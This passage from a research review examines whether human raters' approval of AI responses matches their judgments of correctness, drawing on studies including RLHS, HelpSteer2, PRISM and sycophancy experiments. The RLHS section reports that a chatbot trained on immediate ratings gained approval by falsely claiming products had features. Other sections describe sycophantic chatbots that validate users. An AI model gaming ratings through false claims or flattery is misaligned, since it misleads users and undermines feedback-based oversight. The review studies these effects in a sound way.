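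As of early December 2026, Caprini and colleagues had published no results. In their registration, they mention a pilot study whose smallest effect was fairly large, at 0.62 standard deviations, but they don't give its direction. We therefore can't tell whether people in the pilot rewarded or punished an AI for agreeing with their mistakes.

Earlier evidence is compatible with both explanations. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, participants rated like-minded chatbots as more competent, which suggests that agreement affects belief. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by contrast, people tended to choose the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. The arena votes on invalid moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis could fit either explanation, since the voters may well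 have believed their own claims.

The balance may also change with experience. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect chatbots to be sycophantic allow for it when they interpret advice. In their experiment, chatting with an AI moved people who used AI tools at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. If regular users also learn to discount agreement, they should raise their ratings less for answers that merely repeat their own.

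### Rating again after seeing the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people the truth and asked them to rate again, although they studied false product claims rather than agreement with users. They trained one version of a shopping chatbot on ratings given immediately after a conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. They trained another on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had made a decision and learned how it turned out.

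An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. For example, it can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution. Training on immediate ratings can therefore raise approval without making the advice more accurate. If the customer rates in hindsight, after learning the actual resolution, the false claim no longer helps.

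In the human study, 200 people each received a shopping task with a strict requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could see a list of products but not the relevant features, so they had to ask the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the product.

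| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots almost equally until they saw how their purchases turned out. The rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings then fell by 1.09 points, which means that much of its initial approval had depended on false beliefs about the products. Its initial ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well people's purchases had served them.

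The drop doesn't mean that people would react the same way to a chatbot that agreed with them. A television without the required resolution is a clear failure, but people lose very little when a chatbot endorses their wrong answer to a quiz question. The second rating also asked about long-term satisfaction, so it may include disappointment with the product as well as with the chatbot. And because the same people rated before and after the bad news, they may have felt they were expected to change their ratings. Caprini and colleagues avoid that problem by telling different people the truth at different times.

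Much of the study was simulated. The participants were real, but their purchases were fictional, the study assigned their requirements, and the chatbots' replies had been generated in advance. The training involved no people, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, made the purchases, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback.

Liang and colleagues checked this simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. But ten scenarios are few enough that a simulator that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten. Comparing the simulator with the majority also doesn't show how much individual participants disagreed.

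Hindsight also helps only with facts that the outcome reveals. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and the other for $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model did, so the customer bought it. Learning that the racks did adjust would have given her no reason to lower her rating, even though she had paid $180 more than she needed to.

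## The same people asked two different questions

The shoppers who rated a chatbot before and after seeing their purchases had learned new facts in between, but to measure the approval–judgment gap, researchers must change only the question. None of the available studies does this cleanly. The closest ones collected both approval and judgment of the same response and found little or no gap. Others compare people's ratings with priorities they had stated beforehand, or ask paired questions about situations that don't involve AI.

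### Two scores for one response

HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of about 12,000 response pairs, comes close to the right design. Three to five annotators read each pair and scored both responses for correctness and, from 1 to 5, for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues, citing the team that built the dataset, describe almost perfect agreement between a person's judgments of a response's correctness and its overall quality. Taken at face value, this leaves almost no gap between what raters like and what they judge correct. Similarly, the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study rarely preferred a response they had scored as less accurate.

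The agreement could be genuine. Someone who asks how many grams of flour are in a cup has no use for a wrong number, so correctness should decide the overall score.

The near-perfect agreement between correctness and overall scores could also be a halo effect. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test, because they traced disagreements among HelpSteer2 annotators to verbosity or formatting more often than to errors. Suppose one annotator likes long answers and another likes short ones. If a halo effect makes each person's correctness scores follow her overall scores, the two will also disagree about which answer is more correct, although the facts are the same for both. However, the near-perfect agreement describes the whole dataset, and it might not hold for the pairs where people disagree about style.

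Hosking and colleagues' results also point toward a halo effect, since error marks and overall scores matched more closely when the same people gave both. Asking one person both questions in the same sitting seems to make the answers more alike.

Even so, people can distinguish what they like from what they judge appropriate. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then rated four kinds of support. Sycophancy raised ratings of esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths) by 0.73 standard deviations and emotional support by 0.54. It raised ratings of informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) by only 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero. A strong halo effect would have raised all of these ratings. In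 more than a third of votes, Elhassan and colleagues' clinicians also preferred one response but gave both the same accuracy score.

The HelpSteer2 scores therefore probably overstate how closely liking and judging go together, but nobody knows by how much.

### Rankings and criteria

Correctness matters less when a question depends on values, and judging a response then means deciding how an AI ought to respond. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries to consider up to 20 prompts each, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four responses to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. One criterion for the basic-income prompt was that the model should present arguments for and against.

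The researchers combined the criteria into a score for each response and tested the scores on new responses, which 982 people ranked. People ranked the higher-scoring response above the other in a little over 60 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The other 40 percent or so is not a gap between what people like and what they judge appropriate, because the scores pooled many people's criteria. A participant whose ranking went against the scores may have followed her own criteria perfectly but disagreed with the majority about what an AI should do. Averaging the rankings for each prompt raised the match to about 75 percent, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from differences between people and from noise.

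The released data also allow a cleaner test, because participants ranked the same four responses both by personal preference and by what would be best for the world. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Eight of the 14 participants gave identical rankings, and five changed only ties or the order below first place. The remaining participant personally liked an answer that defended beef as part of many cultures, but ranked it last for the world and put a balanced answer first. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one prompt out of nearly a thousand. Hitzig and colleagues focus on the criteria rather than the rankings, so the overall rate of such reversals still has to be calculated.

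### Three chatbots to choose from

The researchers who compared types of support also had 500 people each briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. Each person then picked the chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one.

When asked to explain their choice, participants who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the other two groups to say that they felt understood. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than the sycophantic group to say that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they said that their choice gave the most useful advice.

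These answers don't measure the gap, because nobody rated all three chatbots for objectivity or usefulness. Someone who picked the sycophantic chatbot for being understanding may have thought the challenging one was more objective, or that all three were equally objective. One more question, asking everyone which chatbot gave the most objective advice, would have shown how many people liked one chatbot but judged another more objective.

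The reasons differ from those in Cheng and colleagues' study, where participants often called an affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair". Those participants had each seen only one chatbot. People may find it easier to tell validation from objectivity when they can compare the two, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

What people want in principle may differ from what they choose. In another of the experiments, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be from an AI and from a person close to them. They valued emotional support much more from the person (by 0.77 standard deviations) and informational support about equally from either. Yet the chatbot most people chose stood out for making them feel understood. The comparison is loose because different people took part in the two experiments.

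The neutral chatbot was probably less agreeable than a typical product, because a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies. The sycophantic chatbot might have received fewer votes if it had been compared with a default chatbot.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues used a much larger sample but made a less direct comparison. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants scored from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each and rated the responses. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models. The stated priorities are judgments about how an AI should respond in general, while the ratings measure approval of particular responses.

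Participants called most of the attributes important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, so absolute scores say little about what a person would trade away. The researchers therefore looked at how high each person placed an attribute relative to her other priorities. They modeled the number of rating points she gives for extra amounts of an attribute as

$$\text{points} = \beta + \gamma S$$

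where $S$ is her relative priority for the attribute, $\beta$ is the number of points that someone with an average priority gives, and $\gamma$ is the match between priorities and ratings. If $\gamma$ is zero, knowing what people say they value doesn't help predict what they reward. If it is positive, people reward an attribute more when they say it matters more to them.

The result depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They tried three ways and averaged the match over seven attributes.

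| Measure | Example for "factual and informative" | Average match, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A weighted mix of 12 text features | The mix that best predicted how factual people found a response | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's responses | 0.85 |

Stated priorities had no connection with ratings on the first measure and a small but statistically clear effect on the last. On that last measure, for each standard deviation increase in an attribute, a person whose priority for it was one standard deviation higher raised their rating by about 0.85 points more, on a scale from 1 to 100. The middle result was not reliably different from either of the others.

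The zero is most likely the result of a poor measure. The number of numerals and capitalized words in a response barely tracked how factual participants found it, so a preference for factual answers wouldn't be expected to show up in that count. The number of cautionary phrases likewise barely tracked how safe a response seemed. The third measure also benefits from averaging many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise in individual scores.

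People who cared more than usual about factuality favored the models that others found factual. General quality could have produced this third result, since models that people found factual also tended to strike them as helpful, creative and safe. But the match between priorities and attributes remained, at 0.29, after the researchers removed each model's overall reputation, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

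Nobody checked whether those models were actually more factual, and participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. The third measure therefore links what people say they value to what other people perceive, and both groups could be wrong about accuracy in the same way.

#### Length, which the survey left out

The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals, but all three affected the ratings. With the prompt, model and other features held constant, a response that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. For comparison, the highest and lowest scores in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. When people later compared two responses from the same model, length added only 1.84 points.

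The survey never asked participants to judge length, so these figures don't show that they rewarded it against their own judgment. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to search the comments participants wrote after their conversations, and found that 7 percent had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 percent for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

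People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even in conversations they had not commented on. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never asked, roughly canceling the average bonus for length. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments written before the conversation in question. A person's relative priorities among the seven general attributes did not help predict how much they rewarded length.

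This is the best evidence in PRISM against a wide approval–judgment gap. On length, at least, what people asked for matched what they rewarded. In the ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23 on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 percent of participants went against the general preference and favored shorter responses.

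Asking people for their reasons would have revealed less. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favorite response. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the response did on that attribute and were almost unrelated to the response's length. People may report an impression accurately without knowing what caused it.

### Instructions in people's own words

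PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences as if they were "instructing an AI language model how to behave". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter. Some people wanted human-like behavior or strict safety limits, and others explicitly rejected them.

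Comparing the 49 percent with the reward for length doesn't show that people ask for truth but reward length instead. The coding scheme left out requests about brevity and style, so nobody knows how many of the same people also asked for long or short responses. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants usually rewarded factual correctness when an AI annotator detected a difference in it. Participants' own answers averaged about 40 words and record what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truth may still have cared about it.

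People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to state unpopular views. A response that cites a health agency and declines to speculate would satisfy the first group and could annoy the third. If someone in the third group rated it low, she would be following her own judgment, but a researcher using the first group's definition would record a gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that many people distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a single rating can't record.

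### Personal choice and social norm

The most carefully paired questions come from *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), a study of etiquette. It gave 200 people in five countries short descriptions of social situations in which a local custom conflicted with someone's personal preference. For example, a diner in the United States might leave the customary tip of 15 to 20 percent or just round up the bill. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that favored the personal preference over the custom.

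| Participants' country | What I would do | What people consider appropriate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1 | 30.0 | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9 | 18.6 | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9 | 21.8 | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9 | 26.8 | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9 | 41.1 | −7.2 |

Brazilian participants allowed themselves more freedom than they thought the norm permitted, while South African participants followed customs that they didn't think people required. If each country supplied a fifth of the 4,098 answers, the margin of error on each difference is about six points, so only the Brazilian gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Pooling the countries would hide the Brazilian gap, because the differences run in opposite directions. Opposite differences among people within a country could cancel in the same way.

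The study reveals little about the size of the gap for AI responses, because participants judged human behavior and the second question concerned other people's standards rather than their own. Someone can believe that most people expect a large tip and still think the custom is wrong. The study does show that people give different answers to paired questions even when length and flattery play no part, and that the direction of the difference can depend on who is asked.

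Borah and colleagues also put the two questions to six AI models. The models favored the personal preference in 32.6 percent of answers about their own choice and 15.3 percent of answers about the norm. That gap of about 17 points is larger than any country's, which is a warning for researchers who would rather use AI models than human participants.

### How often people contradict themselves

PRISM participants occasionally rated nearly the same exchange more than once, so Ghafouri and colleagues could estimate a retest baseline. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (19.9 percent) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

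The same researchers also searched for similar prompts and found a much higher figure, about 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. Those pairs may include different responses to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently. PRISM has about 8,000 opening prompts with up to four responses each, enough to produce nearly 48,000 such pairs, so the lower figure is the safer baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the typical participant was inconsistent 56.4 percent of the time, which is close enough to the higher figure that it may have the same problem.

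Even the lower figure may exaggerate how inconsistently people rate substantial answers. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and 18 of them were greetings, thanks or similar small talk. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and probably had no stable opinion of it.

Judgments can be just as unsteady as approval. For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and 29 percent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. Some of the difference comes from the change in wording, so this isn't a pure retest, but it suggests that researchers can't assume judgments are steadier than approval.

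Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people. In one comparison, they changed the question from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?" Two participants (about 13 percent) changed a score by at least 15 points when only the wording changed. The survey can show that such shifts happen, but it is too small to establish how common they are.

If a fifth of people's scores moved by 15 points between a liking question and a judgment question, repetition alone could explain the change.

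### How large the gap is

The table puts the studies in rough order of how closely they approach a clean test.

| Study | What the same people gave | Difference found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, as described by Zhang and colleagues | Correctness and overall scores for the same response | Almost none | A halo effect may link the scores |
| Elhassan and colleagues | Preference and accuracy scores for the same responses | 2.1% of preferences went against the person's own accuracy scores | Same |
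| Prolific | Overall choice and four specific ratings | In about 17% of votes, at least one rating went against the choice | Includes noise; task performance is broader than correctness |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Rankings of responses and criteria for good ones | Pooled criteria matched a little over 60% of choices | Mixes in differences between people |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Choice of chatbot and reasons for it | 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot; no gap measured | Reasons cover only the chosen chatbot |
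| Chen and colleagues | General priorities, then ratings | Match of 0.00 to 0.85 points, depending on the measure | Priorities don't concern particular responses |
| Borah and colleagues | Personal choice and perceived norm | 2 to 12 points, in both directions | Etiquette, not AI responses |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they include shares of votes, regression coefficients and differences between percentages. Naveed and Fain's "accuracy–approval gap" doesn't belong among them, since its accuracy figures come from test questions rather than participants' judgments.

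The direct comparisons suggest a small gap between what people like and what they judge correct, though a halo effect could be hiding a larger one. There is no good estimate of the gap between what people like and what they judge appropriate. The missing test would ask the same people which of two AI responses they like more and which is closer to how an AI ought to respond, with the questions in random order and some repeated later.

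Such a test would need only 1,000 pairs to estimate the net gap to within about 2.6 percentage points either way, if people's two answers differed in 18 percent of pairs. It would need somewhat more if each person judged several pairs. Finding people for the retest is also feasible, since Chen and colleagues mention a follow-up study that brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years.

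## How instructions and question wording change ratings

Developers can adjust ratings statistically after collecting them, but they can also try to get better answers from raters. They can reword the question, write guidelines, ask about each quality separately, train the raters, pay them for accuracy, or tell them how the company will use their answers.

These measures address different gaps. If a rater likes one response but thinks the other is more accurate, a question about accuracy lets her report that judgment but doesn't make it more reliable. Extra time or a bonus for correct answers could lead her to check facts, which would narrow the judgment–truth gap. Guidelines could help with both gaps, though she may follow them by reporting the developer's judgment instead of her own. Controlled tests are scarce, and the most detailed ones used paths in a simple video game, not text.

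### Choosing between paths in a game

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change how people choose without changing what they value. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick, and a coin adds one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most three moves long.

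A system that learns from such choices needs an assumption about what people are comparing. They might compare the points each path has earned so far, which the researchers call partial return. They might instead compare how much each path loses relative to the best possible play, which the researchers call regret. When two paths share a starting point and the game involves no chance, the path with less regret is the one with the higher value of

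$$\text{points so far} + \text{most points still available}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that path A picks up two coins but leads away from the destination. It has earned −1 points so far and can still earn 42. Path B skips the coins and heads for the destination, so it has earned −3 points and can still earn 46. Someone comparing points so far should choose A (−1 against −3), but someone comparing quality of play should choose B, which has the higher possible total (43 against 41).

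The researchers randomly assigned participants to a comparison group or to a group they tried to steer toward one of these rules. In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, they showed the relevant number beside each path but didn't tell anyone to use it. In the second, with 10 people per group, they taught participants to calculate the number and gave them 18 practice pairs, 12 with feedback. These participants then judged 50 pairs from a different map. In a follow-up, the researchers taught the rule in the van game and tested people in a space game with different point values.

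The last experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group steered toward that rule.

| Intervention | Points-so-far rule | Best-play rule |
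|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| New question only | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing the number raised the match by 27 percentage points for one rule and 20 for the other. Training worked for both rules in the game where people learned them, but only the points-so-far rule carried over to the new game. Rewording the question raised the match by 10 percentage points for the points-so-far rule and made no clear difference for the best-play rule.

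Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the best-play rule and then a second game tired participants. Those who learned the best-play rule reported more trouble focusing, and less confidence in applying what they had learned, than those who learned the points-so-far rule. They also had less room to improve, since people in the comparison group already followed the best-play rule 73 percent of the time.

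In another follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can have a bad outcome. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to where the van ended up. The question significantly increased the influence of decision quality on people's choices, but had no significant effect on the influence of where the van ended up. Even this carefully chosen wording had an unintended effect, so developers who reword a question should check what the new version measures.

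#### How far to trust the figures

Trained participants also answered a different question from the comparison group. They had to say, for example, which path had the highest score so far, while the comparison group said which path they preferred. Some of the 22-point and 7-point gains may therefore have come from the wording rather than the training.

The groups were also very small. The researchers' statistical tests treated each choice as independent, although one person's choices tend to be similar. If individuals' match rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, which is a guess, the 10-point effect of rewording would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

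Exclusions also make the results less certain. The researchers dropped people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the comparison group but only 1 of 11 from the best-play group. The training may have helped people understand the game, but the people who remained in the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

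Participants did not always agree with the rules they followed. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the points-so-far group averaged 4.2 and the best-play group 6.3, but both groups followed their rules about 75 percent of the time. Raters trained to prefer short answers might likewise favor them without believing they are better. The approval–judgment gap would then look smaller only because the raters were applying someone else's judgment.

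Getting people to follow a rule more closely did not always produce a better system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained systems to play the game using people's choices. Most of the interventions led to good play more often, but training people in the points-so-far rule led to comparatively poor play, even though their choices matched the rule much better.

### What carries over to text

The two rules differ only when people compare sequences of decisions. Chatbot training mostly compares single responses, so developers can't reuse the questions about outcomes and decision-making unchanged. The percentages don't apply to chatbot training either.

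The experiments show that people who have learned the same facts may choose differently when the question changes. They also suggest that changing the question has little effect when people already use the intended criterion. If the same is true of text, asking which response is more correct should change few ratings of simple factual answers, where people usually prefer the correct one anyway. It should change more ratings when the less accurate answer is friendlier or more detailed.

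Displaying the relevant number is harder to imitate for text. The closest equivalent would be a verified fact-check beside each response, which requires someone to establish the facts before the rater answers. Developers could display word counts much more easily, but a word count is unlikely to reveal padding.

Text can also mislead people through its tone or by telling them they were right, which a path on a grid can't do. In Hosking and colleagues' study, even raters whose task was to find errors missed more of them when the response was worded assertively. A better question may get raters to report what they believe, but the wording of the response can still influence that belief.

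### Written guidelines

Guidelines can tell raters which qualities matter most and what to do when they conflict. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. When labeling training data for the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about".

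Even in the final evaluations, raters could choose a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were told to pick the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That instruction is close to a question about approval, while most of the guidelines call for judgment.

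Because the raters judged different responses at the two stages, the results don't show how many rankings the reversal in priorities changed. Ouyang and colleagues did compare screened and unscreened raters. They selected their main raters partly for agreement with the researchers, and later hired others without screening. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the same rate as the screened raters. They agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened raters. Screening seems to have made little difference to overall preferences, though raters weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

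Anthropic gave raters more freedom when it collected HH-RLHF, the dataset in which longer and more agreeable replies tended to win. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that its researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Some selected workers received extra advice, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reproduces. Anthropic encouraged them to treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. It also suggested asking the model nonsensical questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether it would correct them. Because Anthropic chose these workers, comparing their ratings with other people's wouldn't isolate the effect of the advice.

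#### Guidelines against length and false confidence

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave raters much more specific guidance. The dataset adds direct comparisons to Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Raters had to consider four qualities in order: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. The researchers encouraged them to search the internet when unsure of a fact. They also told raters to

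- prefer a response that challenges a false premise in the question;
- prefer a response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer;
- penalize needless length, and choose the shorter response if the two are otherwise tied.

Raters who followed this advice should have been less inclined to reward agreement, assertiveness and length. But the examples they received were less consistent. In one, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the answer key ranks the much longer one higher for its style, formatting and additional facts. A rater might reasonably conclude that the more detailed response is usually better.

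After scoring both responses, each rater said which was better and by how much. This preference had a 0.90 correlation with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. The correlation is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because "helpfulness" may be close to what raters like overall, and a rater's general impression of a response may have influenced both the scores and the preference (a halo effect).

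The correlation is also based on averages, calculated after the researchers had removed much of the disagreement between raters. They kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded pairs where these three still differed widely. This raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). An individual rater's preferences probably followed her helpfulness scores less closely than the correlation of 0.90 suggests.

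When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined ratings still favored one of them 45.5 percent of the time. Some of these preferences may reflect biases the guidelines were meant to reduce, and others may come from the guidelines' own instructions for choosing between otherwise equal responses.

### Reasons and causes

Raters also explained their preferences, usually in about 100 words. An AI model then classified one explanation per pair by the qualities it mentioned.

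| Quality mentioned | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style, such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy-related factors, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues take the last two figures as a sign that their guidance directed raters toward substance, since earlier research had found that these factors substantially influence ratings. "Style" here excludes length and formatting, and nearly a quarter of the explanations mentioned verbosity.

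An explanation records what a rater believes, or is willing to write, about her choice. Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, she may be wrong about what influenced her. For example, a response's confident tone might lead her to think it is more accurate. She would then sincerely write "more accurate", and the AI model would count her explanation under correctness. The researchers had also told raters which qualities should decide their choices, so raters had reason to mention those qualities even if something else influenced them.

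Other evidence from the same raters suggests that style still mattered. Verbosity was a common source of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined in HelpSteer2. The raters had all received the same advice about needless length, but some may have considered the extra detail useful and others padding.

The larger problem is that every rater received the guidance, so we can't tell whether more than 5.9 percent of explanations would have mentioned style without it. The earlier research can't be used to estimate this because it measured how features of responses were related to people's choices, not how often people mentioned those features. Sycophancy might have been a rare reason even without the guidance, because raters were reading other people's prompts, and many prompts contain no opinion for a response to agree with.

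Researchers could test the effect of the guidance directly by giving it to a random half of the raters and having everyone judge the same pairs. Suppose the longer response wins 60 percent of the time without guidance and 55 percent with it. Researchers would need about 1,530 independent choices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat more if each person made several choices. Wang and colleagues collected 24,698 usable explanations, each from an individual choice, so they could easily have collected enough choices for this test.

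The same limitation applies to the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that people slightly disliked padding and jargon. The researchers told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify every evaluation in detail. These instructions may have made participants less tolerant of padding than ordinary users are, but the studies can't test this because all participants in the studies of length, jargon, structure and sycophancy received the same instructions.

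### Training raters to judge text

Companies that supply raters often train them, and the training could affect which response they choose and how strongly they express their preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters from the company Scale AI usually expressed clear preferences on the general, scientific and coding tasks, while raters from another company, Translated, more often reported slight preferences on the multilingual tasks. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

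Neither explanation is enough on its own. The coding tasks in the new dataset and the tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference came from the same collection of prompts, and Scale AI's raters judged both. Yet the preferences were strong for the coding tasks and mostly slight in the older dataset. The kind of task, the responses or the rater training may have changed between the two datasets, and the data don't show which of these mattered.

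Developers can use the strength of raters' preferences to train a reward model. In a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a comparison marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". If rater training led people to mark stronger preferences, their choices would then have more influence on the reward model, even if they still chose the same responses.

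In none of these datasets were raters randomly assigned to different training, so we can't use them to estimate how training changes the preference for length, confidence or agreement. The new-game experiment is a reason to test trained raters on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A rater who learns to spot padding in travel advice may miss it in legal analysis, especially if she also has to learn the subject.

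### Separate questions

Developers can ask raters about helpfulness and safety separately and weigh the two themselves, instead of telling raters how to weigh them. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, its 2022 chatbot. Some raters chose the response they preferred at each turn of a conversation. Before choosing, they answered whether a reply needed outside knowledge, and whether responses that cited evidence were plausible and supported by it.

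In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind used a separate task to look for broken rules. Participants received one rule, such as a ban on making assumptions about the user. They tried to get the dialogue agent Sparrow to break it during a reasonable conversation, then reported whether they had succeeded. Raters could therefore prefer a response without also judging that it followed the rules. InstructGPT's raters also answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, but they still had to consider helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together when ranking responses.

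Separate questions can show when people like a response they judge inappropriate, but don't guarantee better judgments. Separate scores did not significantly help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers, although Hosking and colleagues' raters seemed to give errors more weight after looking for them. Looking for errors may draw raters' attention to them, but it doesn't help when raters lack the knowledge to recognize an error.

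*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a small study of coding assistance, also asked raters to set correctness aside. Six annotators each completed 12 comparisons, reading a description of an imaginary user and judging which of two responses served that user better. The researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion. The annotators compared the responses on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and mental effort, before giving an overall preference. The study had no second group judging which response was more correct, so it doesn't show how far the two criteria diverge. With only one set of instructions, it's also unclear whether people can ignore correctness on request any better than they can ignore tone.

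### Bonuses and warnings

A bonus for correct answers is most likely to help when raters know how to check and can do it quickly. It might not help much when raters have as little time as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. More time isn't always enough, since the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study had 20 minutes and still missed many wrong answers.

Bonuses work only for questions with verified answers, such as whether a date is wrong. There is no verified answer to how warmly an AI should comfort someone. If a company pays a rater for matching its own opinion on that question, she has a reason to guess what the company wants.

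Developers could also warn raters about sycophancy, for example by telling them not to reward a response merely for agreeing with the user. Raters might then check more carefully whether the agreement is justified, or they might mark down every response that agrees, although the user is often right. A useful test would include both correct and mistaken user claims, and count how often the warning led raters to reject agreement with each kind.

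None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned raters to receive an accuracy bonus or a sycophancy warning, so they don't measure how either one affects ratings. Caprini and colleagues' planned experiment won't measure the effect of bonuses, because it offers incentives to all participants.

### Telling raters how their answers will be used

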